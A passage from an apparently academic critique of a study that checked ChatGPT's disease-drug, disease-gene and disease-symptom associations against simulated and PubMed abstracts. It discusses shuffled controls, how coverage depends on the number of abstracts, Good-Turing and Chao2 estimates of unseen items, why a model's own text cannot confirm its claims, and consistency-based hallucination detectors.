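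The control also takes little time. Hamed and Rocha estimate under two minutes per 1,000 simulated abstracts, so 99 shuffles on a set of that size would take at most a little over three hours. The researcher would not have to pay for any new text.

Without this control, the coverage rates cannot support the conclusion that ChatGPT's associations were "not random". One possible shuffle of the sample drug pairs matches breast cancer with zidovudine, asthma with fluoxetine, and hypercholesterolemia with carbamazepine. A doctor who saw this version next to ChatGPT's would have trouble telling which was random. By contrast, a shuffle of the sample symptom pairs that matched asthma with frequent urination would look clearly worse than the original. Quite possibly, the symptom list would beat the control easily and the drug list would not.

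A model could beat a random shuffle by a clear margin without associating any cancer drug with the right tumor. The shuffle often pairs a cancer with a drug for some unrelated condition, such as an antidepressant, so the model could win just by putting cancer drugs in abstracts about cancer. To test for more specific knowledge, the researcher could shuffle only within a field, so that each cancer gets a drug for another cancer.

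Beating the control shows that two terms are linked in the texts, but the link can be of the wrong kind. Carbamazepine and aplastic anemia should occur together much more often than by chance, because doctors watch for aplastic anemia as a side effect. If ChatGPT listed carbamazepine as a treatment for aplastic anemia, that dangerous claim would match many abstracts and help the list beat its shuffled versions. In simulated abstracts, a high result would show that the models had learned to write the two terms together, but not whether the relation between them is the one on the list.

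### Co-occurrence as a first filter

The rule's main advantage is speed. Hamed and Rocha estimate that a computer can check 5,000 associations against PubMed in 30 to 50 minutes. The rule also needs no training data, and anyone can see why a pair passed by opening the abstract. These are good reasons to use it as a first step, as long as something else decides whether the claim is true.

Researchers can use the search this way to choose what to read. For an average disease-drug association, it narrows a collection of at least 250,000 abstracts to about 107. An expert can then open a few of them and see whether the drug treats the disease, causes it or merely appears in the same list. The 250 associations on the drug list with no match are also worth examining, since some will be inventions and others will be true claims with unusual names. At five minutes each, this would take about 21 hours.

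Matching claims to abstracts works best for drugs, which usually have standard names, and much less well for symptoms. In the most recent PubMed collection, 38% of the symptom associations had no match, many of them probably because of their wording. A filter that discarded all unmatched associations would lose many true claims.

A language model could do some of the reading, since it can judge whether an abstract supports the whole claim, but such judges have weaknesses too. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic methods for judging whether a summary agrees with its source. They first trained a simple program to predict human judgements from surface features such as shared words. All six methods did well on summaries where these features gave the right answer and worse where they were misleading. More advanced methods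 can therefore still depend partly on the kind of word overlap that makes co-occurrence unreliable.

Negation was a particular difficulty. When Ramprasad and Wallace reworded sentences to use negation without changing their meaning, the scores from two of the methods, including MiniCheck, often fell. For example, they changed a sentence saying that an author was mistaken about the date of a test to say that the author did not realize the test was not on the expected day. A judge needs to handle negation well in medicine, where "did not improve survival" and "improved survival" share most of their words.

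The most reliable of the six was a prompt that asked GPT-4o-mini to score the summary directly. Ramprasad and Wallace found a different fault in this method, using an existing dataset that includes Wikipedia articles altered to support false claims. The summary that agrees with the altered article should get the higher score. It usually did, but in 3.1% of cases GPT-4o-mini gave a higher score to a summary that was true but unsupported by the article. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases. The model's own knowledge had affected scores that should have depended only on the text. An expert should therefore check a sample of such a model's decisions before anyone relies on it to sort true associations from false ones.

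## How the number of abstracts sets the coverage rate

GPT-4o's simulated abstracts matched 14.29% of the disease-drug associations. Generating more abstracts can add matches but can't remove any, so the same model would have scored higher with more abstracts and lower with fewer.

### Expected coverage after n abstracts

Let p be an association's inclusion rate, the probability that one newly generated abstract contains it. The abstract misses the association with probability 1 − p. If the abstracts are independent of one another, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one therefore contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the expected coverage rate is the average of this over the whole list:

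expected coverage rate after n abstracts = average of 1 − (1 − p)^n over all associations

Ecologists use the same expression to predict how many species a survey will find. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes a version in which a species replaces the association, and a trap, net or timed survey replaces the abstract.

The formula assumes that the abstracts are independent of each other, which is doubtful, though the associations don't have to be. Hamed and Rocha ask the model for a list of abstracts in one response, so the earlier abstracts affect the later ones. The model might avoid diseases it has already covered or keep returning to them. A careful analysis would treat each response, not each abstract, as one independent sample.

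To see the size of the effect, suppose that all 2,625 disease-drug associations had the same inclusion rate and that GPT-4o wrote exactly 5,000 abstracts. A coverage rate of 14.29% then requires (1 − p)^5000 = 0.8571, so p is about 0.00003, or one abstract in 32,000. With this value, the formula gives the expected coverage for other budgets:

| Number of abstracts | Expected coverage rate |
|---|---|
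| 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.3% |
| 10,000 | 26.5% |
| 50,000 | 78.6% |
| 250,000 | over 99.9% |

The model, the list and the matching rule are the same in every row.

### Unequal inclusion rates

The PubMed check shows that real inclusion rates are far from equal. Disease-drug pairs averaged 107 matches each in the 2020–2024 collection, but 9.5% of them had none. If every association had been equally common, nearly all the counts would have been close to the average.

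Generated text is just as uneven. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 30,000 times to list 20 mathematical theorems. The prompt encouraged variety and rare theorems, but the Pythagorean theorem still came up 29,848 times.

When rates are unequal, the first abstracts contain mostly the common associations, so coverage rises quickly and then slows down. The table above therefore gives a lower bound on expected coverage for budgets under 5,000 abstracts and an upper bound for budgets over 5,000. With 1,000 abstracts, GPT-4o's expected coverage could be between 3% and 14.3%. With 250,000, it could be between 14.3% and nearly 100%, depending on how many associations the model includes rarely and how many it never includes.

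### Rankings that reverse

Two hypothetical models show why this matters for comparisons. Model X includes 15% of the associations, each at a rate of 0.01, and never includes the rest. Model Y includes all of them, each at a rate of 0.00002.

| Number of abstracts | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 2.0% |
| 5,000 | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 15.0% | 18.1% |
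| 250,000 | 15.0% | 99.3% |

With 5,000 abstracts, X would rank first in coverage, but Y passes it near 8,100 and keeps rising. X's abstracts contain an average of about four of the 2,625 listed associations each, while Y averages about one per 19 abstracts. X repeats a narrow set of claims, but the listed claims that Y makes cover a wide range, even though they appear rarely. A single coverage percentage combines how often a model states listed associations with how many different ones it can state, and the weight of each depends on the number of abstracts.

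Researchers have found such reversals in tests that give a model several attempts at each problem. These tests usually report pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves, which follows the same formula with attempts in place of abstracts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell as training went on, and the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts.

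Not every lead disappears as the number of attempts grows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on recalling facts. The trained models had a substantial lead with up to 64 attempts, but it narrowed as the number approached 256. In *AuXSpec* (2026), where models write formal specifications for computer programs, the model with reinforcement learning led at every budget. It solved 88.2% of the problems within eight attempts and 96.3% within 256, while the model it started from solved 85.7% within 256. We therefore can't tell from a result at one budget whether the ranking would hold at another.

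### The reported budgets

Since the coverage rate depends so heavily on the number of abstracts, a reader needs to know that number. The two publications give several:

| Source and purpose | Number of abstracts |
|---|---|
| Hamed and colleagues, simulated abstracts | about 5,000 per model |
| Hamed and Rocha, instructions for preparation | 5,000 |
| Hamed and Rocha, step-by-step instructions | 1,000 |
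| Hamed and Rocha, explanation of the expected results | about 1,000 per association type |
| Hamed and colleagues, PubMed check | 250,000 to 650,000 |

A thousand abstracts for each of the three association types would make 3,000 per model, which matches none of the other figures for simulated abstracts. The discrepancy matters because Hamed and Rocha offer the 2025 percentages as a benchmark for anyone repeating the test. If GPT-4o's 14.3% came from 5,000 abstracts, a laboratory that follows the step-by-step instructions and generates 1,000 could get as little as 3% from the same model. If the 14.3% came from 1,000 abstracts, a laboratory that generates 5,000 could get as much as 54%. Either laboratory might wrongly conclude that its model differed from the original.

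The PubMed instructions have a similar gap. The protocol describes saving one file for each period and association type. PubMed limits each download to 10,000 abstracts, so someone who followed this literally would search at most that many, a twenty-fifth of the smallest number in the 2025 study.

Generating enough text to match the PubMed collections would be slow. Hamed and Rocha allow 16.5 hours for 5,000 simulated abstracts when the program requests them one after another. At that pace, 250,000 would take 825 hours, or more than a month. Making the PubMed collection smaller is much easier.

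### PubMed coverage by publication period

The number of abstracts may also explain a trend that the authors link to ChatGPT's training. Hamed and colleagues divided their PubMed abstracts into three periods and found that coverage was highest in the latest one. The table gives the coverage rate for each period, with the average number of matching abstracts per association in brackets:

| Association type | 2009–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
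|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-drug | 85.7% (31) | 88.5% (56) | 90.5% (107) |
| Disease-gene | 83.3% (90) | 83.3% (83) | 89.2% (214) |
| Disease-symptom | 49.0% (9) | 53.2% (14) | 61.9% (31) |

Hamed and colleagues conclude that publication date played a role and suggest that the trend may indicate how ChatGPT was pretrained. If the model learned more from recent papers, its claims should match recent papers better. But a larger collection of abstracts would also produce more matches, whatever the model had learned. The study doesn't give the number of abstracts in each period.

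The negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts that vary widely from item to item, allows a rough check. Under this model, the share of associations without any match is

(1 + m/k)^(−k)

where m is the average number of matching abstracts per association, and k is small when a few associations account for most of the matches. For the drug list in 2009–2014, the average of 30.71 and the unmatched share of 14.29% give a k of about 0.46. A larger collection of the same kind of abstracts would raise m and leave k unchanged. If k stays at 0.46 and m rises to the averages reported for the later periods, the formula predicts coverage of 89.2% and then 91.9%. The study found 88.5% and 90.5%. For symptoms, the same method predicts 52.4% and 58.4%, and the study found 53.2% and 61.9%.

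So the growth in the number of matches accounts for most of the rise in coverage. It is less certain that larger collections caused that growth. The average count for drugs rose 3.5-fold, while the largest collection in the study was only 2.6 times the size of the smallest. If those sizes describe the separate periods, something else must have contributed, such as abstracts that mention more of the listed terms. Even so, a 2.6-fold increase in size alone would raise the drug rate from 85.7% to about 91%, but the symptom rate only from 49% to about 56%. Size is therefore enough to explain the drug trend, but probably not the symptom trend.

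Another weakness of the training explanation is that new papers repeat old knowledge. An abstract from 2022 that mentions insulin and diabetes matches a claim the model could have learned from a text written decades earlier. The authors' example of losartan and hypertensive heart disease also goes against the trend, because the two papers they cite for it come from the earliest years of the study.

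In the same study, coverage of pairs of genes and biological processes jumped from 23.2% in 2009–2014 to 83.3% in 2015–2019, too large a change for the number of abstracts to explain. Hamed and Rocha suggest that ChatGPT may not have been trained on publications from the first period, when researchers had yet to discover much of this knowledge. However, the figures for the two later periods (83.26% and 89.15%) are identical to those for disease-gene associations. This is possibly a copying error, so the figures should be rechecked before anyone interprets the jump.

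### Comparing collections at equal effort

Ecologists have the same difficulty when one team sets 50 traps and another sets 500. They usually correct for it with rarefaction, which means calculating how many species the larger survey would have found with only 50 traps. A researcher comparing collections of abstracts would repeatedly draw random subsets of equal size from each collection and compare their coverage rates. A formula can replace the repeated drawing if the researcher knows how many abstracts contain each association.

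In an invented example, 5,000 abstracts match 375 associations, of which 200 occur in exactly one abstract, 60 in exactly two and 115 in three or more. A random half of the abstracts has a 50% chance of containing an association that occurs once, about a 75% chance for one that occurs twice, and at least an 87% chance for each of the others. The expected number of matches in 2,500 abstracts is therefore 100 + 45 + at least 100, or roughly 250. Halving the number of abstracts lowers the coverage rate from 14.3% to between 9% and 10%. If every association had a 50% chance of inclusion, the rate would fall to about 7.2%.

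The published program can't supply these counts for simulated abstracts because it stops at the first match. Removing the instruction to stop would fix this, and a researcher who still had the abstracts would not need to generate new text.

Rarefaction could also test the paper's explanation that GPT-4o's coverage was low mainly because it wrote so few abstracts. A researcher would draw 5,000 abstracts at random from the PubMed collection and run the matching again. If the negative binomial model holds for such a small sample, coverage of the drug list would drop from 90% to somewhere between 37% and 53%, depending on the size of the full collection, which is still well above GPT-4o's 14.3%. The number of abstracts would then explain much of the gap but not all. The rest could come from the model's narrow choice of subjects or from the targeted searches used to build the PubMed collection.

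Comparing samples of equal size isn't always fair. Chao and Colwell point out that a sample of a given size can be nearly complete for a place with few species and very incomplete for a richer one. Ecologists therefore also compare samples that are equally complete. Models X and Y are an extreme case, because after 5,000 abstracts X has included almost everything it ever will and Y has included less than a tenth. For language models, a simple improvement would be to publish the coverage rate for several numbers of abstracts, so that readers can see whether it has levelled off.

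### Estimating what has not appeared yet

A researcher can estimate what more abstracts would add to coverage without generating them. The basic method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. They needed to know how often new messages would contain code elements that had not appeared in any message intercepted so far.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, use an urn of colored balls to explain the problem. If we draw a sample of balls, returning each to the urn before drawing the next, the missing probability is the probability that the next ball has a new color. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of colors seen exactly once divided by the number of draws.

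An abstract can contain several associations, so the same calculation gives an expected number rather than a probability. In the invented case, 200 associations occur in exactly one of the 5,000 abstracts, so the next abstract should add 200 ÷ 5,000 = 0.04 new associations on average, or one for every 25 abstracts.

The reason is easiest to see with one extra abstract. An association that is new in abstract 5,001 occurs in exactly one of the 5,001 abstracts. If the abstracts are in arbitrary order, each is equally likely to be the one containing any such association. The expected number of new associations in the last abstract is therefore the number that occur in only one abstract, divided by 5,001. The researcher has only the first 5,000 abstracts, but the number of associations that occur in just one of those is a close substitute.

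The more obvious method of estimating each association's inclusion rate, dividing its count by 5,000, gives every unseen association a rate of zero and overstates the rates of rare ones that happen to appear. An association with a true rate of 0.00002 will usually be absent from 5,000 abstracts, but if it appears once, its estimated rate is 0.0002, ten times too high.

The Chao2 estimate goes a step further and gives a minimum for the number of associations still unseen. If Q1 associations occur in exactly one abstract and Q2 in exactly two, then

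number still unseen ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × Q1² / (2 × Q2)

In the invented case this is (4,999/5,000) × 200² / (2 × 60), or about 333. The reasoning has three steps:

1. By the Good-Turing estimate, the inclusion rates of all the unseen associations add up to 0.04.
2. A similar estimate puts the average inclusion rate of the associations seen once at (2 × 60) / (4,999 × 200), or about 0.00012.
3. Unseen associations should be no more common on average than those seen once. If each contributes at most 0.00012 to a total of 0.04, there must be at least 333 of them.

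Of the 2,625 associations on the list, 2,250 have no match in the abstracts written so far. An estimated 333 or more of these would turn up if the model kept writing, which would raise the coverage rate from 14.3% to at least 27%. Chao and Colwell's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 226 to 491 for this estimate. If the true number were 333, their method for estimating extra effort shows that about 12,900 more abstracts would bring the total to 90% of the 708 associations (the 375 already matched plus the 333), and finding all of them would take about 73,000 more.

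The method would predict the reversal between models X and Y. After 5,000 abstracts, nearly all of X's associations have appeared dozens of times and almost none only once, so the estimate of unseen associations is close to zero. Y has about 250 matches, of which about 238 occur once and 12 twice. The formula correctly estimates that about 2,375 of Y's associations are still unseen.

The formula works so well for Y because all of Y's inclusion rates are equal. Chao and Colwell show that its estimate is nearly exact if the unseen items are about as common as those seen once. If many unseen items are much rarer, the estimate is only a minimum, and minimums can't be compared accurately between groups. A model with a minimum of 700 associations might include fewer in total than a model with a minimum of 600. Chance matches also enter the counts, so some of the associations the formula predicts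 would be accidental pairings.

### Unseen knowledge in nine models

Li and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to nine language models, to find out how many theorems and diseases each could name. They asked each model for 20 theorems 30,000 times and for 50 diseases 3,000 times. They discarded names that they could not find in outside databases, merged different names for the same item, and counted how often each item appeared. A refined version of the Good-Turing method, which also uses the numbers of items seen two, three or more times, then predicted how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. These are the results for six of the models:

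| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems, estimated total | Diseases seen | Diseases, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more theorems at every frequency, but a larger share of GPT-4o's were rare, which suggests that more had yet to appear. Qwen2.5 7B named more diseases than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. Between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that named more has the lower estimated total in both subjects, but it is a different model in each.

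Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new items it contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times the size of the visible part. The totals in the table depend on a much longer extrapolation, from 600,000 requested theorem names to 60 million, and they note that the uncertainty grows the further they extrapolate. The reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o is plausible, but the tests on hidden data do not establish it.

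The number of responses may also have differed between models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not in the table above, several of the most common theorems appear almost exactly 5,000 times, while for other models the most common appear about 30,000 times. This suggests the researchers had only about 5,000 usable responses from Claude, so its count of 120 theorems is hard to compare with GPT-4o's 702.

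Clearer instructions, more names per answer and a higher temperature also raised the estimated totals. An estimate based on simulated abstracts would likewise depend on both the model and its prompt.

None of these methods can show whether an association is true. Before counting, Li and colleagues had to remove invalid names, using sources such as Wikipedia and the Human Disease Ontology. Without that step, invented names would have raised the estimates, because an invented disease is likely to appear only once, and the method's estimate of how many items are still unseen rises with the number of items seen once.

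*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, makes the same separation. It divides a model's possible outputs into valid items the model has already produced, valid items it has yet to produce, and invalid items. The Good-Turing estimate measures how much variety remains in the output, which can include invalid items.

The coverage formula contains only inclusion rates and the number of abstracts. If a model includes the false pair of asthma and zidovudine as often as a true pair, both are equally likely to be matched, however many abstracts it writes. With equal inclusion rates and 250,000 abstracts, GPT-4o's coverage would exceed 99.9% even if a third of the list were false.

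## Why a model's own text cannot confirm its claims

A match in simulated abstracts could still be evidence that a claim is true if models included true associations more often than false ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely a model's writing habits follow the facts. The simulated abstracts can't be used to check this, because the same habits produced them.

### The circular step

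Suppose that ChatGPT lists carbamazepine as a treatment for breast cancer, and a simulated abstract then contains both terms. This is a reason to trust the claim only if abstracts are more likely to contain the pair when the claim is true than when it is false. We can expect this of real abstracts because if a drug helps patients, trials tend to show it, and researchers write about the trials. A simulated abstract is written without a trial, and its text depends only on the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the prompt, and the random draws that select each token. The prompt doesn't mention the claim, and the random draws don't depend on medical facts. The facts about carbamazepine can therefore affect the abstract only through what the model learned in training, which is also where the claim on the list came from.

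Call the model's tendency to write two terms together the strength of the learned link. The circularity then takes this form, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(claim is true | strength and match) = P(claim is true | strength)

Suppose a researcher already knew that a model includes a certain pair in one abstract in 2,000. Whether the pair appeared in a particular set of abstracts would then depend on chance, not on what the drug does.

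In practice nobody knows how strong the link is, so a match provides some information. It suggests that the link is strong, which makes the claim more probable if strong links are more often true. But a match measures strength only roughly, so it can't make the claim more probable than knowing the exact strength of a strong link would.

### Several copies of the same newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein described a similar mistake in *Philosophical Investigations*, where he writes that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". In his example, someone is unsure whether they remember a train's departure time correctly, and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture can confirm the memory only if the picture is itself correct, and the person can't test that in imagination. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that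 its report is true.

Wittgenstein was discussing whether a person could give meaning to a word that nobody else could understand, but his newspaper example applies to any check of a source against itself. A second copy of the newspaper will correct a printing error, such as a smudged number, but it will repeat any error in the reporting.

If ChatGPT listed zidovudine for asthma because of one unlikely random draw, the pair should be rare in its simulated abstracts, but if the model learned the error in training, every further text it writes has the same chance of repeating it.

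### When agreeing witnesses add support

Philosophers disagree about what agreement between sources can prove. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, traces one dispute to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 imagined several unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. False witnesses would be unlikely to agree by accident, because each could choose among a huge number of stories. Lewis thought that agreement could therefore make the story very probable, provided that each report had at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that the reports didn't need even that credibility, as long as the witnesses were independent.

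Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. It is easiest to follow with odds, the probability that the story is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after two reports = odds before × P(report 1 | true)/P(report 1 | false) × P(report 2 | true)/P(report 2 | false)

If witnesses are equally likely to tell a story whether or not it is true, their testimony doesn't change the odds that it is true, even if there are a thousand of them. If each witness is twice as likely to tell the story when it is true, each one doubles the odds, so two witnesses turn even odds into 4 to 1, and three turn them into 8 to 1.

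The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence. This means that once we know whether the story is true, hearing one report tells us nothing more about whether the other witness will repeat it. Otherwise the second factor has to take the first report into account:

P(report 2 | report 1 and true)/P(report 2 | report 1 and false)

A second copy of a newspaper repeats the report whether or not the report is true, so both probabilities are 1. The factor is therefore also 1, however reliable the newspaper is. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues similarly that when we can predict with certainty that experts will agree, their shared opinion carries only as much weight as one expert's opinion.

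People can also fail to be independent without speaking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions*, distinguish four notions of independence and show that the right one depends on what causes people's opinions, including any evidence they share. Suppose that twelve jurors separately read the same forged letter. Once we know what the letter contains, we can learn nothing about one juror's vote from another's, so the votes are independent in that sense, but they are not independent evidence of guilt because they all depend on the forgery. With another thousand jurors, we could measure more precisely how convincing the letter is, but we would learn nothing more about the crime. Similarly, a model's claims and the abstracts it writes both depend on its training text.

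A dependent opinion can still carry information. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects a contrary principle in Alvin Goldman's work as not true in general. For example, a doctor who adopts a colleague's diagnosis may have chosen that colleague for good reasons, so the choice can be evidence for the diagnosis. This exception doesn't apply to the simulated abstracts, because the model that writes them never sees the list and so doesn't judge which claims to repeat.

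### What a match is worth in numbers

An invented example shows how much a match can add. A model lists 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true. It has a strong link for 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, so strength is a real but modest sign of truth. A claim with a strong link has a 90% chance of a match in the simulated abstracts, and a claim with a weak link has a 10% chance. These are the expected results:

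| Link and result | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link, match | 504 | 432 | 85.7% |
| Strong link, no match | 56 | 48 | 85.7% |
| Weak link, match | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |
| Weak link, no match | 396 | 288 | 72.7% |
| All claims with a match | 548 | 464 | 84.7% |
| All claims without a match | 452 | 336 | 74.3% |

A researcher who sees only the matches would raise the probability that a matched claim is true from 80% to about 85%. A researcher who could measure the strength of every link inside the model would put the probability at 86% for claims with strong links. The matches would then add no information, because among claims with the same link strength, strong or weak, matched and unmatched claims are true equally often.

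Suppose the researcher uses an independent source instead. It also confirms 58% of the true claims (464), but only 5% of the false ones (10), so a claim it confirms has a 98% chance of being true. Someone who counted only the confirmed true claims would see no difference between the two checks, but the simulated abstracts also confirm 84 false claims.

The 5% figure describes a source that rarely supports false claims, such as an expert reading the relevant trials. A source outside the model isn't necessarily that reliable. For example, the PubMed check uses independent texts, but its matching rule is loose enough that false claims can still pass.

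### Why more abstracts weaken the evidence

With most kinds of evidence, a larger sample helps. Under the at-least-one-match rule it does the opposite. Suppose that the probabilities of 90% and 10% apply to 5,000 abstracts. The model then includes a claim with a strong link in about one abstract in 2,200, and a claim with a weak link in about one in 47,000. If the model keeps writing, the weak links catch up:

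| Number of abstracts | Strong links matched | Weak links matched | Share of matched claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90% | 10% | 84.7% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19% | 84.0% |
| 25,000 | over 99.9% | 41% | 82.6% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 65% | 81.3% |
| 250,000 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 80.0% |

With 250,000 abstracts, nearly every claim has a match, so a match no longer helps separate true claims from false ones. The share of true claims among the matched ones falls back to the original 80%, while the coverage rate rises from 55% to almost 100%. A reader who treats the coverage rate as a measure of trust would therefore trust the claims most when a match provides the least evidence.

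A missing match is still informative because it becomes a sure sign of a weak link. Even then, 73% of the unmatched claims are true, so the researcher could not just discard them.

Counting every match would prevent the decline. In 250,000 abstracts, a claim with a strong link would appear about 115 times on average and one with a weak link about five times, so the researcher could determine the strength of each link almost exactly and reach the 86%. More abstracts could not improve on that, because false claims with strong links would appear as often as true claims with strong links.

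### Separate prompts and the "independent process"

Hamed and colleagues defend their test by arguing that the simulated abstracts came from an "entirely independent process" and differ in form from the list, a set of structured records. The separate prompts do rule out direct copying from the list.

The separation provides independent random draws. A kitchen scale that reads 50 grams too high illustrates why these are not enough. If a cook weighs the same bag of flour ten times, averaging the readings removes most of the random error, but the average is still 50 grams too high. The readings are independent of each other once we know how the scale behaves, but the cook would need a second scale to discover the fault.

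Hamed and colleagues say that the abstracts drew on the models' "pre-trained knowledge" about diseases, symptoms, genetics and drugs. The list drew on the same kind of knowledge and, for GPT-4o, the model in the published list prompt, on the same parameters. So although the abstracts and the list were generated separately, the abstracts could repeat the list's errors.

This defense is also in tension with the paper's conclusion that the associations were "not random". If the list and the abstracts agree more often than chance would predict, something must connect them. Both could reflect real medicine, or the model could be repeating the same associations in both, including mistaken ones. Agreement alone fits either explanation. To choose between them, a researcher needs to know whether the abstracts also support the list's false claims.

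That suggests a direct test of independence. An expert picks 100 false claims from the list, avoiding any where the drug and disease are connected in some other way, such as through a side effect. The researcher then runs the shuffled-pair control on these claims alone, leaving out any new pair with a real connection. If the abstracts were an independent check on the list, the false claims would match them about as often as the shuffled pairs do. A clearly higher match rate would mean that the abstracts repeat the list's errors. Hamed and colleagues did not run such a test, so their only evidence of independence is that they requested the list and the abstracts separately.

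The change of format is more useful, because some errors depend on how a question is worded. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model repeatedly answered no, once giving 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. When the researchers asked whether 3691 could be divided only by 1 and itself, the same model answered yes. If they had only repeated the original question, the false answer would have looked reliable.

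An abstract is a much bigger change of format than a reworded question, so it could in principle expose errors that only appear in lists. But the test with simulated abstracts can't register a conflict, whereas *SAC3* treats a conflicting answer as a warning. An abstract that denied a claim would count as a match, and a missing match doesn't count against the claim. Changing the format also wouldn't expose an error that the model makes in every format.

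### Where agreement does predict truth

The circularity argument limits what a match can show, but a match might still show a lot. If models had strong links almost only for true claims, their own text would be a useful check even though it came from the same source. There is good evidence that self-consistency often predicts correctness. A model tends to repeat a fact that appeared in thousands of accurate documents in its training data, but when it guesses a birthday, it gives a different date each time.

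Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales built a detector on this idea in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which Hamed and colleagues mention as an earlier way to assess factuality. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style passages about 238 people and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. For each passage, they generated 20 more from the same prompt and checked whether these supported each sentence of the original. If GPT-3 called someone a lawyer in the original passage but gave a different profession in most of the others, the sentence got a high suspicion score.

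About 73% of the sentences contained errors, so ranking them at random would give an average precision of 73% in finding those with errors. The best version of SelfCheckGPT reached 93% without using a database or any information from inside the model.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, applies the same idea to short answers. The researcher asks a question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

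entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0. Five answers of one kind and five of another have an entropy of 0.69, and ten different answers have 2.30. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

The usual measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for a version that compared the wording of answers without grouping them by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues' method targets arbitrary errors that change from one sample to the next. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it learned from erroneous text.

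Rewording the question helps further. The full method in *SAC3* generates several versions of each question, checks that they have the same meaning, and puts them to the tested model and a second model. On two sets of open questions, the AUROC rose to 0.88 and 0.77, from about 0.74 and 0.71 for simple repetition. It reached 0.99 on 500 questions about prime numbers, but the correct answer was always "yes", so that score is weak evidence of how the method performs on ordinary questions. The second model contributed to these gains, so they overestimate what one model can do alone.

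These results are a serious objection to the circularity argument because they show that a model's own text can contain useful evidence about its errors. However, they do not transfer directly to simulated abstracts. In all three methods, every new sample addresses the same subject as the original claim, so each sample could contradict it. A simulated abstract usually concerns a different disease, so the absence of a claim from that abstract is very weak evidence against the claim.

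Questions about medical associations can also have many correct answers, so variation between a model's answers is normal. Dozens of drugs treat hypertension, so a model that lists losartan and then writes an abstract about another blood-pressure drug has not contradicted itself. Two different answers do reveal an error when only one can be right, as with the target of a drug that acts on one protein.

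### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy leaves out. They asked each question once at temperature zero and 15 more times with random sampling. If all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong, they counted a self-consistent error. They then measured how well several kinds of detector distinguished such errors from correct answers, and compared this with errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC values over four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia:

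| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Trained classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy went from best to worst. Values below 0.5 mean that it tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. This happened because the wrong answers in this comparison never varied, so their entropy was close to zero, while some of the correct answers did vary.

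That part of the result follows almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. The rest of the table is more informative, because the definition didn't require the other detectors to do worse. Even the classifier, which had access to the model's internal calculations and was trained on labelled examples, was less able to distinguish self-consistent errors than other errors from correct answers. It still did much better than chance, so the model's internal state contains some information about these errors that repeated answers don't show.

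Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models from two families, ranging from one billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones, and sometimes slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones on a test. A perfect detector of inconsistency would catch 75% of its errors. If a larger model makes 100 of each on the same test, it is more accurate, but the detector would catch only 50% of its errors.

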